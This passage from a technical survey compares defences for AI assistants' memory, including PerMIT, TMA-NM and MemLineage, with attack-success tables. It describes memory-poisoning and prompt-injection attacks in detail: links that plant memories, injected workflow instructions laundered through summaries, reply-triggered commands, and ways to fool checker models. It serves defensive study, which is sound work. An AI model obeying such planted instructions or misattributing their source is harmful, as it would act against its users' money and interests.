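| Retrieved text chunks, no defence | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Running history, no defence | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, every request accepted | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, requests checked by a model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row covers three checkers: the assistant's own model and two small Qwen models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. None of them let an attack through.

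The row above it is more informative about the design, because attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even with an approver who accepts everything and so gives no protection. On Kimi K2.5, the highest rate without a defence was 80%. PerMIT replaces the whole memory system, including the way it searches, so the table does not isolate the effect of hiding text. The zeros also do not show how well the checkers would recognise hostile values, because the reader sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack, which left the checker nothing harmful to judge.

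Attacks also had a 0% success rate in eight of the 16 undefended configurations, including all four with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so no defence could have improved on those results. Tests on three more models partly shared this limitation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in up to 75% of tests on Gemma-4-31B and up to 40% on Qwen-3.6-27B, but never on GPT-5.5. With PerMIT and a model as checker, no attacks succeeded on any of the three.

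The benchmark's samples are also small, with about twenty test cases for each configuration, so one successful attack changes the attack success rate by about five percentage points.

A determined attacker could probably do better than these tests suggest. Trojan Hippo used an automated search to adapt its emails to each defence, but nobody has yet run such a search against PerMIT's live checkers. An attacker who knew that a small model approved requests could try thousands of wordings on a copy of it. Jiang and colleagues say this remains an open question.

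### What an approval does and does not cover

An approval in PerMIT covers one exact value and one tool, but not the purpose, the time or the other arguments in the call. If the user approves a new bank account for a small payment in April, the assistant can send a much larger payment to the same account in June without asking again. TMA-NM is stricter, since its approval also fixes the amount and expires after one use. PerMIT's rule interrupts the user less often but lets an attacker do more with a single mistaken approval.

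The assistant can also combine values that the user approved separately. She might approve an account number for one payment and an amount for another, and never see the two together.

Approved text counts as trusted even if it is hostile or false. The planning model can read it from then on and may be influenced by it. In the standard version, the model can also pass approved text to tools that the developer has not classed as sensitive. A private number approved for an email could end up in a web search if the developer has not classed the search tool as sensitive. An optional rule requires separate approval for non-sensitive tools too.

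Whatever the user types also counts as trusted, even if it is false. In the refund example, the customer's claim to have an enterprise account would count as trusted, while the company's billing record would not until someone approved it. If the customer counted as the user, she would also be the one approving the record. PerMIT therefore suits a personal assistant whose user has no reason to deceive it. A customer-service assistant would still need a separate store for verified facts, with checks that the company controls.

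## Whether trust labels stay correct as memories are saved, summarised and passed through tools

Blocking a payment, hiding an email from the planning model and sorting memories into stores all depend on an accurate record of where each memory came from. If the software labels a stranger's text as the user's own words, that text gets all the user's authority. A label can be wrong when the software first saves a memory, disappear when the assistant rewrites the memory, or change to a more trusted one when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text.

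In tests of an action gate built by Xu and colleagues, even a modest share of missing or false records did harm, and false records were more dangerous. The researchers tampered with the gate's records in 726 scenarios based on AgentDojo, the benchmark of single-session tasks. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went ahead fell to 81.4%. When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

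### Text the user sent but did not write

Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant through a link containing a prewritten prompt. The assistant's website copies that prompt into the message box. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using these buttons to plant memories in visitors' assistants.

Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence what an assistant remembers, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. A typical prompt asked the assistant to summarise an article and remember the website as a trusted source for future conversations. The most aggressive ones added passages of advertising copy. Every case involved a real business, and one was a security vendor. The technique takes little skill, because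 free software generates the buttons. The software's makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attack did work in Microsoft's demonstration with a made-up website. After one click, the site appeared among the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source.

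A system that labels memories by channel would probably file such a prompt as a user claim, because the text arrives in the message box of a logged-in user who chose to click the button. The saved record might then read "the user said that this site is her main source for financial news", although she never said so. This mistake is serious in a three-store design, which relies on the user's latest statement to decide what she prefers. Louck proposes an alarm for when a source's claimed identity stops matching its authenticated one, but it would not go off here because the message did come from the user's session.

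The software can avoid this mistake by labelling the text as outside content when it reads the prompt out of the link, which it has to do before it can fill in the message box. The assistant could still summarise the article, as the user wanted, but it would ask her before following any instruction in the link to remember something. *PerMIT* already treats pasted text as untrusted, and it gives the planning model no sign that the user pasted anything. The same treatment would suit text from a link.

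It would also inconvenience people who paste their own addresses, notes and account numbers, because they would have to confirm them before the assistant could use them for a payment. If a user edits a pre-filled prompt, the software has to label each part separately or treat the whole message as untrusted. If a user retypes an attacker's text from a web page, the software will label it as the user's own.

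### What summaries do to the source

Laundering hides a memory's untrusted origin. It can happen when the memory is rewritten, when a trusted tool repeats the text, or when several planted sources seem to agree.

Xu and colleagues give an example of laundering through rewriting. An agent reads a web page containing an instruction to resume a workflow called PM-A011 whenever it sets up monitoring. The agent later summarises what it has read and saves the instruction as a "user workflow memory". The new memory describes the workflow accurately but doesn't mention the web page, so it looks like one of the user's habits.

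If nothing prevents it, models seem to misstate the source of outside content almost every time they save it to memory. In the tests, six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote memories from task histories. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention tracking sources. In the cases based on AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of memories misstated their source in this way, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. A store can therefore be full of mislabelled memories even when few attacks succeed, and a more capable or more obedient model might act on those memories later.

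All six models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Some current models may preserve more of the context, since a few in Leong's experiments saved the attacker's address only as part of a security warning.

In synthetic tests where a prompt asked the model to write down its sources, attacks still succeeded 96.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and every time with Llama3-8B, because no software acted on the notes. A filter that read the notes stopped all of these attacks, but it stopped none when the summary had already lost its sources. The software has to attach the label before or during summarising, because it can't reliably recover the source from the finished text.

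Trust labels are harder to keep correct in long sessions because of compaction, the step in which the agent summarises a conversation that no longer fits in its context window. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traces attacks on released coding agents through this step and up to actions the agents actually carried out. An ordinary memory manager decides which items to save, so software can check each decision. But a compaction summary has to cover the whole window, and it merges the user's requests, web pages and tool results into one text. The only safe label for that text is the lowest trust label of anything in the window.

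A summary can also mislead when its label is correct. Suppose the customer asks for her refund to go to the new account, then changes her mind two messages later. A summary that keeps only the first message is correctly labelled "user claim", because it contains only her own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes a gate that checks an action against the user's complete messages from the session, in their original order. The gate blocks the action if a message is missing, repeated or out of place. It protects only one session, so an assistant would have to store the original messages as well as the summary to provide the same assurance months later.

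### How MemLineage passes distrust along

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, handles rewriting by storing parent records and weights with every memory. These form a graph, with a link from record p to record c if p was in the model's prompt when the assistant wrote c. The weight w(p, c) estimates how much p influenced c.

The software can set these weights in several ways. The simplest is to give every record in the prompt a weight of 1, which captures every influence the software can see but also counts records that had none. A second language model can instead score each record's influence. A third method reads the attention values inside the model that wrote the memory, but it needs access to that model's parameters, and Ouyang and Hou have not yet tested it.

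Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so a higher number means less trust. A new record takes the highest number among its strong parents, meaning those whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose the assistant writes its April summary with the customer's message (level 0) and the finance email (level 3) in the prompt, and the threshold is 0.3. If the email's weight is 0.5, the summary gets level 3 and the assistant can't use it to justify a payment. If the weight is 0.2, the software ignores the email and the summary counts as trusted.

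Distrust passes down a chain of rewritings as long as every link is strong. If one link falls to the threshold or below, the label is lost from there on. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with a scoring model that becomes less confident at each rewriting. It gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 0.7 times the one before, so the weight of link K is 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1):

| Rewriting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
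|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the new link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the untrusted label remains after two rewritings but is lost at the third. Keeping it through three rewritings requires a threshold below 0.44, and keeping it through five requires one below 0.22. A developer who tested only a single rewriting might choose 0.5 and lose the label in longer chains.

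The paper gives lower ceilings, 0.30 for three rewritings and 0.10 for five, because it tested only thresholds of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and some higher values. Its ceilings are the highest tested values below the formula's limits of 0.44 and 0.22. By the formula, 0.20 would also work for five rewritings. The paper's introduction associates the 0.30 ceiling with a single rewriting, but its results show that 0.50 still works after one rewriting.

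The falling weights come from a script, and although Ouyang and Hou call the pattern realistic, they have not measured it on a real scoring model. Such a model compares each summary with the records that were in the prompt, so there is no obvious reason for the weights to fall just because the chain is long. The example does show that a single low weight in the chain is enough to lose the label. With the simplest method, every weight is 1, so the label is kept through any number of rewritings at any threshold below 1.

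MemLineage treats a record as trusted if none of its sources has a weight above the threshold. An attacker can exploit this default. In scripted tests, an attack succeeded when the agent saved a summary without naming its source, and also when the source's weight was 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3. A hostile document could also include text designed to make the scoring model give it a low weight. Ouyang and Hou pass the document to that model as quoted data, with an instruction not to obey it, but acknowledge that some risk remains.

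Stricter settings stopped these attacks in the scripted tests. The software can refuse sensitive actions based on a record without parents, count every link with a weight above zero, or lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction to send an email. Her message had no parent because she wrote it herself, so she would have had to confirm it again.

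### Trusted tools that repeat an attacker's text

An attacker's text can also get a more trusted label by passing through a trusted program. Suppose the assistant copies the new bank details from the finance email into the notes field of the customer's billing record. When the assistant looks up that record in June, the billing system returns the bank details with the rest of the record. A system that labels data by channel would mark them as coming from an authenticated tool.

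Lin and colleagues describe hostile content spreading when an agent passes it to a tool or writes it into a shared file. They also cite experiments in which researchers switched off the agents' memory and some agents then left goals in shared files for later agents.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, gives the result of a tool call the lowest trust level among the inputs the assistant passed to the tool, even if the tool itself is approved. It doesn't try to follow data inside the tool. If the assistant sends the finance email to a translation tool, the translation is as untrusted as the email. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to outside data that a tool reads directly.

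The rule is harder to apply to text that was already in the tool's database. The June lookup needs only a customer number, which is trusted, so checking that call's inputs would not reveal a problem. The software would have to keep a log showing that the assistant had earlier written untrusted text to the record. It could also label individual fields instead of whole results, marking the plan name from the billing system as trusted but never the notes.

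### Louck's comparison of labels, scores and links

Louck argues that a defence against laundering needs a label that can only become less trusted. Let D(x) be the trust level that a defence gives memory x, and let t be any series of laundering steps, such as a paraphrase followed by a tool call. The defence is non-malleable if, for every x and every t:

D(t(x)) ⊑ D(x)

The symbol ⊑ means "no more trusted than". A content score fails this test because a harmless-sounding paraphrase can raise the score. Parent links fail if a paraphrase can remove them. Louck's model checker found such a three-step failure, in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase.

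Louck then tested the three kinds of laundering on eight models. Attacks succeeded in 68% of runs against content scoring, the same rate as with no defence. They succeeded in 47% against lineage, a defence based on parent links, and in none against TMA-NM's origin labels. Lineage stopped false agreement between sources, but attacks of the other two kinds succeeded in about 70% of runs on average. TMA-NM was tested in 192 runs for each kind, so the true success rate could still be as high as 2%.

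The lineage defence allowed an action when it couldn't determine a memory's source. To find out whether this default was to blame, Louck ran a smaller test on three models with a version that refused such actions.

| Rule | Attacks through summarising | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed, clear origin | Legitimate actions allowed, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, allow if unclear | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
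| Lineage, refuse if unclear | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| Origin labels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Refusing actions of unclear origin by default stopped the attacks that used a summary, because the summary no longer had a link to any trusted source. It had no effect on the attacks that used a tool, because the attacker's value had a real link to a trusted tool and the software therefore did not classify its origin as unclear. The rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

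These numbers are weaker evidence about MemLineage than they seem, because Louck's version of lineage assumes that summarising cuts the link to the source. In Ouyang and Hou's main test, MemLineage gave every record in the prompt a weight of 1, kept the link and blocked the attack. TMA-NM needs the same information, because it can treat a summary as untrusted only if the software has a record that untrusted text went into it. Louck's formal model defines a memory's origin as something paraphrasing can't change.

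The two designs are therefore more similar than the gap between 47% and zero suggests. Louck accepts that a lineage system that carried fixed origin labels along its links would be a version of TMA-NM. The result for trusted tools is more useful because it shows that even a complete record of parents fails if the software trusts a tool's output regardless of its input.

### Labels that spread too far

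If trust labels could only be lowered, almost everything a working assistant writes would become low-trust, because its prompt nearly always contains some outside text. The assistant could then rarely act on its memories without asking the user first.

The share of low-trust memories can grow without any new outside content. Suppose a tenth of the assistant's memories are low-trust and it retrieves eight at random for each conversation. About 57% of conversations will then include at least one low-trust memory, and any summary of those conversations will be labelled low-trust too. Once half the store is low-trust, the figure rises to over 99%. Real systems retrieve memories by subject, so the spread would probably be slower and more uneven, but the labelling rule does nothing to reverse it.

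Some researchers accept this drawback. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it. It argues that no general method can determine whether a passage influenced the model's later decisions, and acknowledges that the rule will label some harmless memories as untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, rejects applying the least trusted label in a session to everything in it, arguing that this would make most memory unusable.

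It is not yet known how much of a real assistant's memory would become low-trust after months of use. The closest published evidence is Ouyang and Hou's scripted comparison of gates, in which distrusting the whole prompt blocked every legitimate action. Every prompt in that comparison deliberately included an attacker's text, so the test shows the harm that broad labels do once untrusted text is present, but not how often it would be present in real use.

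One remedy is to label smaller pieces of text. Xu and colleagues give each claim q in a summary no more authority than the least trusted source o that supports it:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

If the April summary contains the claims that the firm is on the standard plan and that it wants refunds paid into a new account, the first can keep the authority of the billing record while the second gets that of the email. The software finds the sources for each claim through stored references or by matching identifiers such as account numbers and web addresses. This works well for a payment because the account number is the important detail, but a claim such as "the firm seems to be closing down" is much harder to trace because it contains no identifier. Claim-level labels also can't show that a hostile email led the assistant to leave something out.

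The software can also write a separate summary for each store. *PerMIT* already does this for untrusted content. Trusted records never enter the reader's prompt, so they can't lose their label there. A three-store assistant could do the same for user claims by summarising the customer's messages without the email in the prompt. The summary would sometimes be unclear. If the customer wrote "yes, those details are correct", a summary of her messages alone wouldn't show which details she meant. But it could include a reference to the email's record, which the software could look up later without changing the label of either text. Separate summaries also require more calls to the model.

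Neither remedy helps when the assistant can't act without a fact that really came from an email. Such a fact has to move to a higher trust level after a check. In Louck's tests, when TMA-NM could no longer accept outside values that independent trusted sources supported, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, while attacks still never succeeded.

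## How a memory may be promoted to a higher-trust store

If no memory could move up a level, the store for verified facts would stay empty, because under the three-store rules even the company's own billing records start as tool-provided data. If a customer's firm changed banks, the assistant could never pay a refund into the new account, no matter how many people confirmed the change. In Louck's tests, task completion fell from 96% to 77%, which gives some idea of the loss, though the size of the drop depends on how many tasks in the benchmark need outside information.

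Promotion is also the one place where the software deliberately lets untrusted information become more trusted. An attacker who can steer it doesn't need any other weakness. Recent designs use four routes:

| Route | Who or what decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The user | One value for one tool, or a single action |
| Corroboration | Software that counts independent trusted sources | One value |
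| Conversion to a restricted record type | Fixed rules in the software | One structured record, for a limited time |
| Accumulated approval | Many users, with a panel for disputes | One shared entry for one tool, for everybody |

### What may influence the decision to trust

Security researchers use "endorsement" to mean raising the trust level of data and "declassification" to mean releasing secret data. Both are exceptions to noninterference, the rule that untrusted data never affects trusted data and secret data never affects public data. Few useful programs can follow that rule completely. For example, a password checker has to accept a guess from a stranger and reveal whether it matches a secret. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) sets out conditions that keep such exceptions safe.

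Robust declassification means that an attacker can't influence what a program reveals. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives the example of a program that publishes u × s, where s is secret and an attacker can change the number u. The result reveals nothing about s while u is zero, but an attacker who sets u to 1 can read s directly.

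Transparent endorsement means a program raises the trust level of data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. Cecchetti and Myers's example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't see Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer's program endorses that as Bob's own bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price. Under transparent endorsement, the program should reject the bid because it contains information hidden from Bob.

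An attacker could use the same trick on an assistant. Suppose the company identifies customers by asking for the last four digits of the bank account on file. The attacker could send an email asking the assistant to fill in the answer from the billing record. The check would pass even though the attacker didn't know the digits. Transparent endorsement would forbid this, because the answer contains information that its supposed author couldn't read.

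The condition most relevant to memory is that endorsement must happen in a trusted context, which Cecchetti and colleagues require so that untrusted data can't influence whether the program reaches that step. Their secure password checker accepts every guess for comparison, and trusted code then compares it with the password. A guess can be right or wrong, but it can't make the program skip the comparison. An assistant breaks this rule if it promotes an email's contents because it found the email convincing. The model may therefore nominate a record for a check but not approve it.

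Louck says TMA-NM applies these ideas, but uses "transparent endorsement" to mean that untrusted data can't vouch for itself. This meaning is closer to the requirement for a trusted context than to the original definition, which is about what the supplier could read.

Kanniwadi and Myers express all of these properties by comparing attackers:

∀A_r ∃A_i : ⟦p | A_r⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A_i⟧

For every real attacker A_r, there is a weaker attacker A_i against whom the program p produces the same outputs and leaks the same information. For robust declassification, A_i can watch but not change anything. For transparent endorsement, A_i can't read anything and can submit only values it chose itself, so it can't submit "Alice's bid plus one".

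They also prove that, for programs that pass certain automatic checks, it is enough to consider an A_i that acts only where the program endorses or declassifies something. Anyone auditing such a program for what an attacker could achieve can therefore concentrate on those points. The proof covers a small programming language, not a language model. But ordinary software moves memories between stores, and a developer could in principle write that software to meet the proof's conditions, leaving a short list of promotion points to audit.

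### Confirmation by the user

Asking the user is the most flexible route, because it works even for a value that no other system holds. The approval should cover an exact value and an exact action, as TMA-NM's single-use authorisations do. In Louck's published procedure, using an authorisation doesn't raise the trust level of the memory it was based on, so the email with the new bank details would stay in the low-trust store after the refund. *PerMIT*'s confirm operation instead creates a trusted copy of the approved value.

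A "yes" typed in the conversation is a poor form of approval, because people often say it for other reasons. Dash and colleagues' benchmark includes hostile commands that exploit this habit because they are triggered by such a reply. HERMES saved 76.00% of these commands and OpenClaw saved 67.89%, compared with 18.25% and 42.67% when the hostile text simply told the agent to save something. Once saved, the reply-triggered commands affected a later session in 92.76% of cases on HERMES and 13.79% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two stages gives an overall success rate of about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw.

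Neither agent had a separate approval screen, so the benchmark doesn't show how users would respond to one. It does show that software shouldn't treat agreement in a chat as permission to promote a memory. The request for approval has to come from the software, outside the model's text, and name the value and what the assistant will do with it, so that a reply to one question can't authorise something else.

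A proper confirmation screen doesn't stop people from approving requests by habit. If an assistant asks several times a day and nearly every request is harmless, users have little reason to read the next one closely. Exact values give attentive users something to check, and narrow approvals limit the damage when users are inattentive. But the tests of *PerMIT* used no human approvers, so they don't show whether users would read what they approve or how often they would notice a wrong account number. The researchers counted the requests but didn't measure how long people would spend on them.

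A company can rely less on the user's attention by asking rarely and showing the new value next to the current one. For bank details, it can also confirm the change through a separate channel, such as the phone call in the refund example.

Using a language model as the approver avoids the problem of bored human reviewers, but it introduces other errors. When the assistant's own model acted as approver on harmless tasks, it rejected between 3% and 14% of *PerMIT*'s requests, depending on the model. Two small Qwen models rejected between 5% and 34%, and the larger of the two wasn't consistently better. These errors block useful memories. Wrongly accepting a hostile memory is more dangerous, particularly if every copy of the assistant uses the same model as approver and an attacker can practise on it.

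### Agreement between independent trusted sources

Corroboration allows a memory to be promoted without asking the user. TMA-NM requires two independent trusted sources, so planted web pages do not count toward promotion, even if ten of them agree.

The hard part is deciding which trusted sources are independent. Louck requires them to have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data source. An internal company register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not. The software records each source's domain and counts all sources from the same domain as one.

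Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker take over trusted sources and use them to support a hostile value. One version of the software only counted sources, and the other also compared their domains.

| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Attacks that succeed, simple count | Attacks that succeed, domains compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% | 67% |
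| Two sources in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Comparing domains only helps if the operator has recorded them correctly. Suppose the company's billing system and its customer database both import bank details from the same supplier form. They may run on separate servers under separate teams, yet one forged form would change both. Louck accepts that such hidden dependencies remain a risk and suggests keeping a map of where each source gets its data.

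Requiring more sources makes an attack harder, but it also means that more legitimate actions lack enough support. In another test, the software allowed an action automatically whenever the number of supporting sources reached the threshold, and never below it. When the threshold was three and there were only two sources, it asked the user. Louck recommends a threshold of two for routine, reversible actions, a higher one for large payments or changes of permissions, and direct approval by the user for the most serious actions. It is not known how often everyday decisions have two independent sources.

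Corroboration is also less useful for new information. If two trusted systems already hold a bank account number, the assistant could have taken it from them, and the email only prompted it to look. If the firm opened the account yesterday, the company's own systems won't list it. An outside check can sometimes help, for example if the bank confirms that the account belongs to the firm, but only someone with authority at the firm can confirm that it wants its refunds paid there.

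### Conversion to a restricted record type

A promotion rule can instead limit what a trusted memory is able to contain. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a defence with two stores, one for candidates and one for trusted memory that the assistant loads automatically. Summaries, tool results and the model's own notes can go only into the candidate store. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, copies a candidate c into the trusted store only if it meets five conditions:

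Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

Schema(c) means the candidate fits a record type defined in advance. The next two conditions require a permitted source and a permitted scope, such as one user's own conversations. Auth(c), the authority the record would carry, and TTL(c), how long it would last, each have an upper limit. The model can propose a candidate but can't change the record types or decide that a candidate fits one. When the assistant later loads the memory, the runtime shows it a fixed rendering of the approved fields and leaves out the original text.

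In the refund example, a contact preference could be a record with three possible values: email, phone or post. An attacker might get the wrong value into the record, but could not use it to store an instruction to forward invoices. The protection is the same as in FIDES, where a reply chosen from a short list can carry only a few bits. The protection weakens if a record type includes a free-text field such as "notes", which could hold almost anything.

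A record type checks the format of a memory but not whether it is true. A forged account number has the same format as a real one, so it would fit any type made for bank details. To keep it out, the condition on sources has to exclude the email, or the developer has to leave bank details out of the list of types. For facts that matter, conversion therefore works best with another check.

The researchers tested the defence on one agent framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. Their working version also searched candidates for known injection patterns, which the formula doesn't include. They don't give separate success rates for the promotion rule, so it is unclear how much the record types would stop alone. The researchers also accept that structured records hold less than free-form notes. For example, an account of why a customer was unhappy with the last three engineers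 is harder to convert into a record than her delivery address.

### Approval by many users

Some useful memories, such as how to reset a certain router, are not about any particular user. *PerMIT* has an optional shared store that pools users' approvals of such memories. Each time a user approves an entry for a tool, the software signs and logs the decision. An identity can approve the same entry only once. Once an entry has N recent approvals for a tool, later users can use it with that tool without confirming it.

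A single valid rejection freezes the entry's promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next k eligible users who need it. People can still use the entry during the freeze after confirming it themselves. If m panel members accept the entry, promotion can resume, and if enough reject it, the software removes it from the shared store. This procedure prevents one mistaken or hostile user from deleting good knowledge.

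*PerMIT* gives an upper limit on the probability that a poisoned entry wins promotion in a single attempt:

P ≤ (1 − q_pre)^(N−f) + Σ C(k−f_s, h) (1 − q_pan)^h q_pan^(k−f_s−h), summed from h = m−f_s to k−f_s

The first term covers entries that nobody rejects. An attacker controls at most f identities, so at least N − f approvals must come from honest reviewers. Each honest reviewer catches the poison with probability at least q_pre, and so misses it with probability at most 1 − q_pre. For a poisoned entry to go unrejected, all of them must miss it, because one rejection would send the entry to the panel.

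The sum is the probability that the panel wrongly clears the entry. The attacker can hold up to f_s of the k seats, so the entry passes only if at least m − f_s of the k − f_s honest members also accept it. Each honest member catches the poison with probability at least q_pan. In the sum, h is the number of honest members who miss it, and C(k−f_s, h) is the number of ways to choose them.

The researchers' example uses N = 10, f = 2, k = 31, m = 20 and f_s = 1, and assumes that honest reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries at each stage. The first term is 0.4⁸, or 0.066%. The panel term is the chance that at least 19 of 30 honest members miss the poison, which is 0.830%. The ceiling is their sum, 0.896%.

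Most of that ceiling comes from the panel, and the panel term doesn't contain N. A larger quorum (the number of approvals required) therefore can't bring the ceiling below 0.830%. More accurate reviewers reduce both terms at once. Putting other values into the formula shows the difference:

| Poisoned entries each reviewer catches | Ceiling with 10 approvals required | Ceiling with 20 approvals required |
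|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.896% | 0.830% |
| 70% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Quorum size matters when the quorum is very small. With reviewers who catch 40% of poison before any dispute and 60% on the panel, raising the quorum from 3 to 14 cuts the ceiling by a factor of 58, from about 61% to 1%. Requiring more than 14 approvals adds little.

The panel can also wrongly remove harmless entries. If honest members accept at least 90% of harmless entries, *PerMIT*'s formula gives an upper limit of about 4% for wrongful removal in this example. Requiring more acceptances would make it harder for poisoned entries to pass but would also remove more harmless ones.

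The promotion rate stayed below the ceiling in five billion simulated attempts with various attack strategies. But the reviewers' accuracy was an input to the simulation, so the result tests the voting procedure and not whether real reviewers catch 60% of poison. The ceiling also applies to each attempt separately. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts, each succeeding at the ceiling rate, would have about a 59% chance of at least one success.

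Fake accounts are another weak point. If the attacker had ten identities instead of two, they could supply every required approval. The first term would then be 1, and the formula would provide no guarantee. A shared store therefore needs a reliable way to limit how many accounts one person can open.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that a reviewer's chance of catching poison stays at 60% even when earlier reviewers have missed it. This may not hold if all the reviewers use the same language model, because if one copy misses a passage, the next probably will too. If eight reviewers always made the same decision, the chance that all of them missed the poison would be 40%, not 0.066%. *PerMIT* reports that correlated decisions raise both the ceiling on promoted poison and the rate at which the panel removes harmless entries, and recommends drawing reviewers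 from different models and different groups of users.

In each run of the researchers' own experiment with working agents, between 12 and 90 agents built a shared store while solving customer-support tasks for a telephone company. However, a single model family explored the tasks, extracted the knowledge and reviewed it. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct memory injections, and none was promoted. With so few attempts, the true promotion rate could still exceed 20%. Direct injections are also easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood about how to fix a fault.

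The promoted knowledge helped some of the models. After 90 agents had contributed, a new agent's average score on tasks it hadn't seen rose from 0.65 to 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 with Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 already scored 0.96 without the shared store and gained almost nothing.

Adding reviewers helps most when they have different evidence. Different models may still miss the same errors if they learned from similar text, and human reviewers may all trust the same official-looking website. Ten people who read the same forged repair guide provide little more assurance than one, but one person who tries the repair on a real router can show that the guide is wrong. A crowd has no evidence about a private fact such as the firm's bank account, so the company needs the bank's records or a call to someone it already knows at the firm.

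## What an attacker confined to the low-trust store can still change

Suppose every label is correct, nobody has promoted a hostile memory, and the attacker can write only to the store for tool-provided data. The finance email then can't authorise a payment. But the company keeps such emails for the assistant to use, so the email can still affect what the assistant says, which records the assistant retrieves and which permitted actions it takes.

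### Why a useful store gives its writers influence

Let B(H, L) be everything the assistant does and shows its user when the high-trust stores contain H and the low-trust store contains L. If no change to the low-trust store could alter this behaviour, then for every L:

B(H, L) = B(H, ∅)

Here ∅ is an empty store. If the equation held for all contents, the company could delete the store without anyone noticing. For the store to be useful, the equation must be false for some contents, and anyone who can supply those contents can change what the assistant does. *PerMIT* applies the same reasoning to planning. A system that blocked all influence from untrusted memory would also block legitimate tasks whose next step depends on that memory.

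An assistant could try to avoid this by ignoring a low-trust memory unless a trusted source agreed with it. The memory would then never supply a fact, but it would still affect what the assistant looked up. The finance email, for example, would still prompt an otherwise unnecessary phone call. Hiding the store from the planning model doesn't remove the influence either. In *PerMIT*, text hidden from that model can still sway an approver's decision.

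The argument doesn't show that the influence is large or harmful. If a web page can only affect whether the assistant suggests the morning or the afternoon train, an attacker gains little from writing to the page. Separation can limit both the kind and the size of the influence.

Blocking all low-trust writes also keeps out information the user needs. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, measured this effect on long two-person conversations, treating one speaker as the user and the other as a possible attacker. More than half of the user's questions depended on something the other speaker had said. Blocking everything from that speaker reduced the share of needed records that the memory retrieved from 39.5% to 21.5%.

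### False answers

The simplest attack is a false statement that the assistant repeats. If an email claims that standard customers now get full refunds, the assistant may tell the customer this. She may then cancel a licence she would otherwise have kept, only to find that the company will refund half.

Louck reports, without giving a rate, that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which doesn't try to prevent them. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, gives figures for a similar attack on a shared company memory. In 15 scenarios, a legitimate user wrote a validly signed entry containing a false claim, and the attack counted as successful if the assistant later repeated the claim. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests.

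Sharma's defence limits how much a single entry can affect the answer. The software retrieves 20 candidate entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A second model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the assistant returns an answer with the most common verdict. Counting verdicts works better than counting identical answers, because false answers tend to repeat the planted text while correct ones vary in wording.

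If p is the chance that a draw includes a planted entry, the chance that at least three of the five draws do is:

δ = Σ C(5, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 3 to 5

This is a ceiling on the attack's success rate. One planted entry among 20 candidates gives p = 0.25 and a ceiling of 10.4%. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The formula gives much higher ceilings when the attacker plants more entries, though Sharma did not test those cases with 20 candidates:

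| Planted entries among 20 candidates | Draws containing at least one | Ceiling on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

The defence therefore needs a limit on how many entries one person can get into the candidate list. It also needs a judge that can recognise a false answer, and a company with a reliable judge could simply reject those answers.

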